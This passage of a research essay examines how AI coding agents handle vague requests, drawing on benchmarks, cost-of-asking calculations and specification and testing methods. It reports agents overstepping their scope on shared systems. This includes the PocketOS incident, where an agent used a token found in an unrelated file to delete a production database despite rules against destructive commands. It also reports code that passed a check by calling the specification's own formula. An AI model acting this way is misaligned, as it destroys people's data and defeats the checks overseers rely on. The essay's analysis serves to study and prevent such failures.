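|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
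| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both safe successes and oversteps. Its actions were no riskier than those of the other models, but it took more of them. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would rank it first, although it also did the most damage.

These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. The prompts were deliberately vague, the models were small or mid-range, and commands needed no approval. Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a "lower-bound stress test", but they also point out that real workplaces have approval steps and more information about which object a person means. Both would tend to make oversteps less common there.

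### Systems that many things share

The rate of over-scope also varied with the kind of system. Ji and colleagues sorted the tasks into nine groups. In seven of them, which include handling issue reports, tidying repositories and removing build files, over-scope occurred in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, which includes capacity, alerts and logs.

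They say this is because deleting one old branch of a repository changes one object, while many operations on a running service change shared settings. Suppose a developer asks an agent to silence a noisy alert from the development system. The agent writes a rule that silences matching alerts, and if the rule is too broad, it also silences alerts about the production system. The developer may not find out until something breaks and no alert arrives.

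Agents usually acted on the infrastructure tasks. Safe success and over-scope both require acting and can't occur in the same run, and together they account for about 90% of the infrastructure runs. Agents therefore acted in at least that many, compared with roughly 65% of runs across all tasks.

The infrastructure figure comes from few tasks, and the paper gives inconsistent counts. It lists seven infrastructure tasks, but its limitations section mentions only three and describes the rate of safe success as near zero, although the reported rate is 12.6%. Seven is probably right, because the groups add up to 69 only with that number. Even with seven, one or two atypical tasks could shift the result considerably.

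### When the agents asked

If an agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal, or a plan or dry run. A person who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 85 and found seven unclear. Agents refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs, so nearly every stop with a usable message was a question or a plan.

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer. The pattern was less regular for vague intent, where Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question. For example, an agent that sees three failed processes can ask which one the person means. When the whole purpose is unclear, there may be nothing so specific to ask about.

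If that is right, agents would probably ask how stale the data may be even less often than they ask about a missing target. An agent adding the price cache has no list of permitted delays to choose from, and the request gives no sign that a choice is missing. The benchmark doesn't test this, because Ji and colleagues left ambiguity about time for later work.

How often agents asked depended mostly on the model. Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 hardly asked at all. The harness also made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan. Ji and colleagues think the harnesses may differ because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, though they didn't test that by adding or removing the tool.

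They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool. Their figures support the claim that the tool leads to more questions, but not that it prevents damage. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped about as often in Codex (32.6% of runs) as in OpenCode (32.2%). The extra questions came with fewer plans and fewer safe successes, which fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The model seems to have asked more in cases where it would otherwise have stopped or acted correctly, and to have kept guessing in the rest. The harnesses also differ in other ways, and nobody answered the questions, so the benchmark couldn't give credit for a question that would have led to the right action. Experiments in which someone replies are a better test of whether asking helps.

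### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues cite an incident at PocketOS as an example of what can happen when a boundary is missing. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

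The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. This required an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single delete request.

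The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume, so the newest backup PocketOS had left was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

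Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives the company's side, and *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* (Financial Express) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

Crane emphasises that the agent was running Anthropic's flagship model, so models more capable than those in UnderSpecBench can also make this kind of mistake.

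### Was the instruction or the access to blame?

Ji and colleagues attribute the PocketOS loss to the instruction. They write that the user meant the agent to work in staging, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. This is hard to check because Crane doesn't quote the instruction, and what he does report suggests a different cause.

When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But if this explanation is accurate, an instruction to "change only staging" wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent already thought it was changing only staging.

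A ban on deleting anything might have worked, but the agent had already ignored related rules. According to Crane, it had been instructed not to guess and not to run destructive commands in Git, the version control tool, unless the user asked for them. The second rule didn't literally cover a request to Railway's API, though its purpose was clear enough. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. In most of UnderSpecBench's tasks, the person does want the agent to change something but leaves the details unclear, so the incident matches the benchmark less closely than the paper implies.

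Limits on access would have been more reliable. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. If the token had allowed only that, Railway would have rejected the delete request whatever the agent believed. If the API had delayed the deletion, PocketOS could have cancelled it. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same action, but its API deleted the volume immediately.

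Crane and Railway disagree about who should have limited the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that customers had been asking for restricted tokens for years. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Each had a reason to shift blame, since Crane was consulting lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, writes that Railway's post apparently admits some responsibility. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

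The agent's access and an API that deleted data immediately therefore look like the main causes of the loss. The agent also made a serious error when it searched for a key and used it, but it's unreasonable to expect every instruction to include "don't use credentials you find in unrelated files", which a person hired for the same job would be expected to know.

Narrower access wouldn't solve the problem in most UnderSpecBench tasks. An agent that has to purge one path from a cache needs permission to purge the cache, and an agent that has to delete one old branch can usually delete others. Access controls can sometimes be limited to a single path or branch, but someone still has to decide which one, and the vague instruction left that out. The price cache is even harder to prevent with access controls, because any agent allowed to edit the endpoint's code can add a cache.

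Ji and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval for operations on shared systems. That would give the person a chance to notice a wrong target, but only if they read the request. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of the approved commands were no doubt harmless, but someone who has approved dozens in a row may well approve a dangerous one. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the name of the volume. This would at least make the person look at what the agent is about to delete.

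## Asking about a missing requirement, or guessing it

UnderSpecBench counted the questions agents asked, but nobody answered them, so it couldn't show whether asking helped. Testing that requires a user who knows the missing details and gives them when asked. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on real software issues, which are bug reports or feature requests.

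### When somebody answers

The issues came from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 from 12 Python projects that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. Each comes with tests that determine whether a fix works. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of every issue and left out the details needed to solve it. The agents then worked in three settings:

- In the Full setting, the agent got the original issue and couldn't ask questions.
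- In the Hidden setting, it got only the summary and couldn't ask questions.
- In the Interaction setting, it got the summary and had to ask questions. A second language model played the user. It held the original issue and answered from it, or replied that it didn't have the information.

All six models fixed more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden setting, by as much as 74%, and they fixed the most in the Full setting. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

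These percentages overstate how much asking helped, because they include what the model could do without any answers. Suppose a model fixes 60% of issues in the Full setting, 40% in the Hidden one and 53% when it can ask. It reaches 88% of its Full score, but the answers restored only 13 of the 20 percentage points it had lost in the Hidden setting.

### Noticing that something is missing

In the Interaction setting, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back details. A developer who forgets to say how fresh cached data must be gives no such hint. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the agent received either the original issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear. A stronger one told it that its success depended on having all the relevant details.

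| Model | Missed a gap, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Missed a gap, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

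Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the stronger prompt. Llama went from asking roughly half the time to nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen never asked.

The gaps in this experiment were also unusually easy to see, because the median summary kept only 3% of the names and other specific items in the original issue. A request like "Make the API faster" has no such obvious gap. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked after the third turn would have counted as missing the gap.

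### A harder test with 2026 models

*Ambig-SWE* tested models from 2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer models is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026). It uses different tasks, so it isn't a replication.

Half of its 300 tasks involve fixing software and half involve writing database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing a detail, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One query is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't specify how quick a stop has to be. The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the missing detail if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

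When given every detail, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing details, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35%, GPT-5.4 17% and GPT-5.3-Codex 5%. On the software tasks, the models solved 67% to 85% when given every detail and less than 10% when they had to ask.

The benchmark's design explains part of this collapse. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each of four gaps 60% of the time will find all four only 13% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is therefore a better measure of whether they notice what is missing. Opus 4.6 had the highest share on the database tasks, at 61%, but no model exceeded 36% on the software tasks.

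When Trinh and colleagues let Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not look at the databases, it found only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. Most gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. Likewise, with the price endpoint, the question of stale data doesn't arise until the agent considers a cache. Telling the agent to ask all its questions at the start would probably not help, because it might still expect to fix the problem with a database index then.

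Asking more often isn't enough either. Only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions on the software tasks addressed a real gap, so a developer would have mostly answered irrelevant ones. But when Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions and finding gaps, it got better at both and solved more tasks.

### Choosing the question

In *Ambig-SWE*, when the prompt forced the models to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.0 per task and Sonnet 4 asked 4.0. Both obtained about the same amount of new information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task's meaning. Sonnet 4 needed fewer questions because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the user was unlikely to know.

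An agent that explored the shop's code and database this way would have only one question left about the price endpoint: how long an old price may stay on the page.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to filter out questions that don't matter. A language model lists possible questions, discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers, and writes two plausible answers to each of the rest. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. The method keeps a question if, for some input, at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. Requiring agreement makes it less likely that one faulty program will produce a false difference.

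Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a list of the questions an agent should ask. When the prompt let GPT-5.5 decide for itself, it asked 15% of the listed questions. With the filter it asked 37%, and half of its questions were on the list. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so GPT-5.5 might notice more with longer to think.

The filter could still discard the question about stale prices because, like an ordinary test of the endpoint, it would detect no difference between TTLs unless a price changed between two reads.

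### TiCoder and the 30-second question

A developer who has never thought about freshness may struggle to answer "What is your freshness bound?" A concrete case is easier to judge, such as "A price changed 30 seconds ago. May the API return the old price?"

TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, developed and tested, looks for questions of this kind. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests from the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If a test passes on G⁺ candidates and fails on G⁻, its score is:

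min(G⁺, G⁻) / max(G⁺, G⁻)

A test scores 1 if half of the candidates pass it and 0 if they all do. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer. When the candidates split evenly, either answer removes about half of them.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the price endpoint. Two speed up the query without a cache, and the other six use caches with TTLs of 5, 20, 60, 60, 300 and 3,600 seconds. Thirty seconds after a price change, four versions could still return the old price and four could not, so the question scores 1. The same question about ten minutes after a change would score only 1/7, because only the version with the 3,600-second TTL could still return the old price.

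If the developer answers no, the agent can rule out four versions. A question about a change three seconds ago would then split the remaining four evenly. If the developer answers yes, all eight versions are still acceptable, because permission to return an old price doesn't make the current price wrong. TiCoder's usual rule therefore has to change in this case. The agent should ask about a longer delay and then choose the fastest version that the answers allow.

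This method works only if the candidates behave differently. If all eight used a one-hour TTL, every test would score zero and the developer would never see the question. The language model must also write a test in which the price changes and time passes.

### Does showing tests help people?

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 programmers from industry and academia, though Lahiri describes all 15 as professional developers. Each person did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. One assistant only displayed the five suggestions. Another first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass, then removed the suggestions that contradicted the answers. The third showed the test inputs and asked for the correct outputs.

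| Assistant | Correct judgements | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five suggestions, no tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Tests to accept or reject | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Tests whose output the user supplies | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and the drop in mental load for both versions were statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

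Some of the improvement probably came from having fewer programs to check, since correct answers left only three or four of the five. The researchers had also chosen the tasks so that the tests would expose one or two faulty programs. In ordinary use, the tests might expose none, and all the programs might be wrong.

In one task, participants had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder remove every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that people might not have noticed the error if the assistant had proposed 3. A developer might likewise accept "the API may return the old price for 60 seconds" because it sounds reasonable.

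They also tested TiCoder on a larger set of programming tasks, using the correct program in place of a user. The share of tasks that GPT-4-32k solved with its first suggestion rose from 67% to 82% after one accepted or rejected test, and to 84% after five. Most of the gain came from one well-chosen question, although real users would make some mistakes that the simulated user did not.

### How often models guess correctly

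An agent that doesn't ask may still guess right. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left different requirements out of the prompts and checked how often three models met them anyway. They counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the outputs met it.

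By this measure, the models guessed the missing requirement in 41.1% of cases. They did much better on format requirements (70.7%) than on conditional ones (22.9%), such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border. Keeping the answer in the same format is closer to a format requirement, while keeping prices fresh is closer to a conditional one, because it makes no difference until a price changes.

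The guesses were also unstable. Adding or removing other requirements in the prompt affected the unstated ones more than twice as much as the stated ones. When a newer version replaced an older model, 5.9% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write skimmable text, a requirement the prompt hadn't mentioned. A developer whose agent has always left prices uncached without being told to can't be sure that the next model will do the same.

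Stating every requirement at once can lead a model to miss some of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 together. These models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at guessing unstated requirements and following longer lists.

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed some of the requirements from 49 small programming problems and turned them into hidden tests. Given the shortened request and one visible test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions to each problem. Of the solutions that passed the visible test, an average of 54.5% per problem failed a hidden test for Sonnet 4.6, and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because there were so few problems, at 40% to 68% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50% to 77% for GPT-4.1.

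These rates don't measure how often ordinary code violates what the developer wanted, because some of the hidden requirements are rules no competent programmer would guess. In one problem, the request is to swap upper and lower case in a string, and the hidden requirement is to reverse the string if it has no letters. In another, the program has to sort a list in descending order if its first and last numbers add up to an even number. A fairer example is a request for the unique elements of a list, where the developer wanted them sorted. Every solution by both models that passed the visible test failed to meet that requirement.

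The models were consistent. In 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet 4.6, either all the solutions that passed the visible test met the hidden requirements or none did. The same was true in 42 of 46 problems for GPT-4.1. Each model seems to have a default reading of a problem that it chooses nearly every time. This causes no problem when the default also suits the developer. For example, both models returned prime factors in ascending order without being told to, because the usual method finds them in that order.

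This consistency is a problem for TiCoder, which finds questions by looking for disagreement between programs. If every program makes the same wrong assumption, TiCoder finds no question to ask. Using several different models might help, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 often failed on the same problems. *CONTRA* partly avoids this problem by telling the model to write programs for two different answers, but the model still has to think of the question first.

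### When a question is worth its cost

A question costs the developer some attention and may hold up the work. A guess costs nothing if it is right. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when:

p · L > c

This is the same as asking when p is greater than c / L.

Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, customers who order are as likely as anyone else to see an old price, and each order based on an old price costs the shop £1 in refunds and complaints. With a 60-second TTL, 4.8% of answers are stale, so the shop loses £480 if nobody notices the problem for ten days. If answering a question takes £5 of the developer's time, the agent should ask unless it is about 99% sure that the shop accepts prices a minute old.

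| What the agent would do without asking | Stale answers | Loss over ten days if the guess is wrong | Ask if the chance of being wrong is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache prices for 5 seconds | 0.35% | £35 | 14% |
| Cache prices for 60 seconds | 4.8% | £480 | 1% |
| Cache prices for an hour | 83% | £8,300 | 0.06% |
| Cache descriptions for an hour | 0.07% | £7 | about 70% |

The last row overstates the benefit of asking, since an old description would rarely cost the shop £1. At 50p per order, the loss would be less than the cost of the question, so the agent should never ask.

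The agent can also make a question less necessary by guessing more cautiously. In the table, a five-second TTL keeps 83% of the speed gain and reduces the possible loss from £480 to £35. An agent running overnight with nobody to answer could use the shorter TTL and ask in the morning.

An answer may not settle the matter, because the developer may not know what the shop accepts or may misunderstand the question. If asking only lowers the chance of being wrong from p to p′, it is worth (p − p′) · L. With a 60-second TTL, lowering that chance from 20% to 5% is worth £72, still far more than £5.

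Irrelevant questions raise the cost of asking. Only 26% of Opus 4.6's questions on the software tasks in *HiL-Bench* addressed a real gap. At that rate, the developer has to answer about four questions to get one that matters, at a total cost of about £19. Asking would still be worthwhile for the 60-second price cache, where a 20% chance of being wrong means an expected loss of £96, but not for the five-second one, where the expected loss is £7.

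Some prompts already contain a rule of this kind. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the request leaves open a choice the user probably cares about. But the threshold is the same for prices and descriptions, and under the cost rule it should be much lower when a mistake would do more harm. Agents are unlikely to make this adjustment by themselves, since in the operations tasks they acted almost as readily on shared systems as on contained ones.

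No threshold helps if the agent doesn't notice the choice. Suppose it notices the freshness question with probability d, asks whenever it does, and otherwise uses the 60-second TTL with a 20% chance of being wrong. The average cost is:

d · £5 + (1 − d) · £96

In *CONTRA*, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions without the filter and 37% with it. If d is 15%, the average cost is about £82, and if d is 37%, it is about £62. These shares come from other tasks, so the amounts are only illustrative. But halving the cost of a question would save less than £1 in either case, so helping the agent notice the gap saves far more than making questions cheaper.

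An agent that has made a choice can also report it, for example by writing "Prices may now be up to 60 seconds old." A developer can read this in a few seconds, and one who objects before merging the change avoids nearly all of the loss. The agent only needs to describe what its cache does, which it can do without recognising that the request was incomplete.

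## A specification for the same API, and how to check it

A developer who knows what the shop can accept can write it down before the agent starts work. For the price endpoint, "make the API faster" might become the six lines in this table. They assume the same traffic as the earlier example, one request a second for each product and a price change every 600 seconds on average. The shop here has 1,000 products. A committed change is one the database has confirmed as permanent.

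| Requirement | Acceptance test | Fault it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: 95% of price requests finish within 100 ms at that traffic. | Request all 1,000 products at random moments for ten minutes while prices change, and time every response. | A cache that is fast only when a test repeats the same few products |
| Freshness: a request made more than 5 seconds after a committed change gets the new price. | Read a price, change it directly in the database, wait 5 seconds and read it again. | A long TTL, or an invalidation that a batch job bypasses |
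| Own changes: whoever changes a price sees the new one on their next request. | Save a price in the admin page and reload at once, on every server. | An employee who sees the old price and thinks the save failed |
| Privacy: no customer gets a price or other data meant for someone else. | Request product 42 as a trade customer, then as a retail customer, and repeat in the other order. | A cache key that leaves out the customer |
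| Files: only the price endpoint's folder may change. | Compare the list of changed files with that folder. | Side effects elsewhere in the program |
| Stopping: if no design meets every line, or the best one needs more database reads than today, stop and ask. | Set an impossible speed limit, such as 2 ms, and see whether the agent reports it. | A limit that the agent relaxes without telling anyone |

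Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar layout in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. They had agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key, and described each store on three "cards", one each for the required behaviour, the hardware and the expected traffic.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, write a specification for the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." It requires flight availability data less than 15 minutes old. The agent may hold a fare by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. For an international trip or a larger increase, it must refer the decision to a person. They argue that written fields make unresolved questions visible. This would help with omissions, since an empty field marked "freshness" is easier to notice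 than a missing sentence. The paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test this, and people could still overlook anything the form has no field for.

### Trying the designs

A cache with a 5-second TTL meets the freshness limit if the TTL is counted from the start of the database read. If it is counted from when the answer arrives 200 milliseconds later, a price can be 5.2 seconds out of date. With a 5-second TTL, however, one request in six misses the cache and takes 200 milliseconds, so the p95 latency stays at 200 milliseconds. A 60-second TTL reduces the p95 to 5 milliseconds, but prices can then be a minute out of date.

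No TTL in between works either. The speed limit allows at most one miss in 20 requests, which requires a TTL of at least 19 seconds, while the freshness limit allows at most 5 seconds. This conflict wasn't visible in the vague request, because any TTL makes the API faster. With both limits written down, the developer can see that a simple cache can't meet them, and can either relax one or build a more complicated design.

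Whether the limits conflict also depends on the traffic. If each product got 3.8 requests a second, a 5-second TTL would meet both limits, so the specification has to include the load. It should also specify whether the p95 covers all requests together or each product separately, because fast responses for popular products can hide slow ones for the rest.

Invalidation on write avoids the conflict as long as every price change goes through the API. A request misses the cache only if the last event for that product was a price change and not another request. With 600 requests for every change, 1 request in 601 misses, and the mean latency is about 5.3 milliseconds.

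But a nightly import that writes straight to the database bypasses the API, so without a TTL the old prices stay in the cache. Adding a TTL as a backstop would bring back the conflict. The import could clear the cached copies itself, but its code is outside the permitted folder, so the agent would have to ask before changing it. The freshness test catches this fault only because it changes the price directly in the database. If the test changed the price through the admin page, it would pass despite the fault.

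A background refresh meets both limits. Every 4 seconds, a separate process reads each price and replaces the saved copy, so customers always get a hit. The read takes 200 milliseconds, so a price can be at most 4.2 seconds behind. But the database has to handle 900 reads an hour for every product, including those nobody looks at. Fetching many prices in one query would reduce the number of reads, but they would continue even when no customers are using the API.

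The refresh needs two more rules. If one refresh fails, the saved price can be 8.2 seconds out of date before the next one succeeds. So the API should stop using a copy 5 seconds after the read that produced it began, and read the database directly. That keeps prices fresh but makes requests slow whenever the database is having problems. The six lines don't specify which limit the API should break in that case, and some shops would prefer an old price to a slow page.

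The other rule is for employees who change prices. They could still see the old price for up to 4.2 seconds after a change. Deleting the saved copy isn't enough, because a refresh that began just before the change can put the old price back, and other servers may have their own copies. A safer rule is to read the database directly for that employee for 5 seconds after each change, by which time every copy shows the new price. Employees make so few of the requests that this doesn't change the p95.

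| Design | p95 latency | Longest lag | Own change visible at once | Database reads per product per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 200 ms | none | yes | 3,600 |
| 5 s TTL | 200 ms | 5 s | no | 600 |
| 60 s TTL | 5 ms | 60 s | no | 59 |
| Invalidation on write, no TTL | 5 ms | unlimited if a write bypasses it | usually | 6 |
| Refresh every 4 s | 5 ms | 4.2 s | no | 900 |
| Refresh every 4 s, with direct reads after a person's own change | 5 ms | 4.2 s | yes | just over 900 |

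The shop may not need a cache. If a database index cuts the read to 20 milliseconds, the endpoint meets the speed, freshness, own-change and privacy lines of the specification without one. An agent told only to make the API "faster" could still add a cache, but an agent given a limit of 100 milliseconds would have no reason to. Adding an index means changing database files outside the permitted folder, though, so the agent has to stop and ask. A developer would probably answer in a minute and be glad the agent asked.

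### From tests to proofs

All the checks so far are tests, which cover only the cases somebody tries. Lahiri describes a range of more demanding specifications. Code contracts, the first step beyond tests, are conditions that a program checks while it runs. Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny, can cover every possible input, and a program called a verifier tries to prove them without running the code. The most demanding specifications are written in specialised languages and are complete enough for software to generate the code from them. One such system has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats.

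The freshness limit could take several of these forms. As a test, it covers one product and one price change. As a code contract, it requires the API to check the age of a copy before using it. This check runs on every customer's request, so it also covers situations nobody thought to test, but it detects a problem only when one occurs. A proof would cover every possible order of events in advance.

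Proofs now take much less effort for some requirements of this kind. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, explain the idea with a counter. Its specification has two statements: a new counter reads zero, and after an increment it reads one more than before. In a database spread over several machines, the second statement becomes "read your own writes", the same requirement as the own-changes line in the price specification. It must hold for every order in which the machines' messages can arrive, and there are far too many orders to test.

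Their system writes the code and the proof together in small steps, and a proof checker examines each step. It produced verified key-value stores for all seven specifications they tried, in an average of 6.8 hours and for $106 each. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, given the same prompt and budget, each succeeded on two of the seven.

The $106 doesn't include writing the specification. All seven specifications existed before the agents started, and an expert in verification and distributed systems helped write six of them. A proof about the order of events wouldn't show that the 5-second limit holds, because that depends on how quickly the database answers. For this shop, the age check and a good set of tests are probably enough.

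### A proof that an empty list satisfies

A proof shows only that the code meets the specification, so the specification needs checking too. Lahiri's two criteria are soundness, meaning that the specification accepts correct behaviour, and completeness, meaning that it rejects incorrect behaviour.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns these into measurements. Take some test inputs with their correct outputs, and make wrong versions of each output by altering it slightly. A sound specification accepts all the correct outputs. Its completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects:

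completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

A specification that consists only of the word "true" accepts everything. It is perfectly sound, and its completeness is zero.

One of the paper's examples is a Dafny method that finds the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 had written a specification with two conditions:

1. If a number is in the result, it is in both lists.
2. No number appears in the result twice.

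Human reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result, [4,5], meets both conditions, but so do [4] and [5]. An empty list also meets them, because it contains no number that could break either one. An agent could therefore write a method that always returns an empty list, and the verifier would prove it correct.

Lahiri's tool gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first condition repairs it by requiring every number in both lists to also be in the result. An empty result now fails because it omits 4, which is in both lists. The repaired version still accepts [5,4], which is fine unless the user wanted the numbers in order.

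Another specification in the same collection was for a method that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a method that always returned a million would satisfy it for any list of small numbers.

This way of checking depends on good tests. The people who built the collection had miscopied the cube of 5 as 25, so the tool reported a fault in a specification that reviewers had rightly labelled strong. Lahiri had also checked only 64 of the 153 specifications when he wrote the paper. More recent work supports the method, at least for small programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), tests exposed every specification defect in the programs studied, though a few appeared only after the researchers added statements that the verifier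 was supposed to reject.

The price endpoint's requirements can fail in the same two ways. "Every price returned is one the product has had" is sound but very incomplete, because a cache that never refreshes would meet it. "Every response shows the database's current price when it arrives" is unsound, because even the original endpoint sometimes breaks it when a price changes while the response is on its way to the customer.

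### Testing the acceptance tests

The developer can check the acceptance tests in the same way before giving them to an agent. The original endpoint is slow but otherwise correct, so it should fail the speed test and pass the tests for freshness, own changes and privacy. If it fails one of those three, the test is wrong. Then the developer, or another agent, can break the endpoint deliberately, for example with a one-hour TTL or a cache key that leaves out the customer. Each broken version should fail at least one test.

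Some faults take repeated tests to find. If the background refresh runs every 6 seconds instead of every 4, a price can lag by up to 6.2 seconds, but the lag exceeds the 5-second limit after only about one change in five. A single freshness test would usually pass. Twenty tests at random moments would catch the fault about 99% of the time.

If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass the tests and still be wrong. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, studied a similar problem with clinical trial criteria, such as age limits for patients. One model wrote a formal specification and another wrote code to meet it. When both worked from the same list of extracted facts, the code passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. When each model read the original text separately, agreement fell to 59.3% with GPT-4.1-mini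 in both roles and 34.4% with the newest pair of models.

Part of that disagreement arose because Maji told one model to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer what the text implied. The 50 out of 52 is more relevant here, because it shows how little a pass means when the code and the check share a source. In one case, the code passed by calling the specification's own formula instead of working out the answer. A freshness test that looked up its expected price in the cache would be just as useless.

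### A perfect score without the library

A requirement can also be in the specification but have no test. In the blog post *The Check Becomes the Spec*, Crosley argues that whatever check an agent can see becomes its real specification. Crosley's evidence comes from an experiment at Microsoft.

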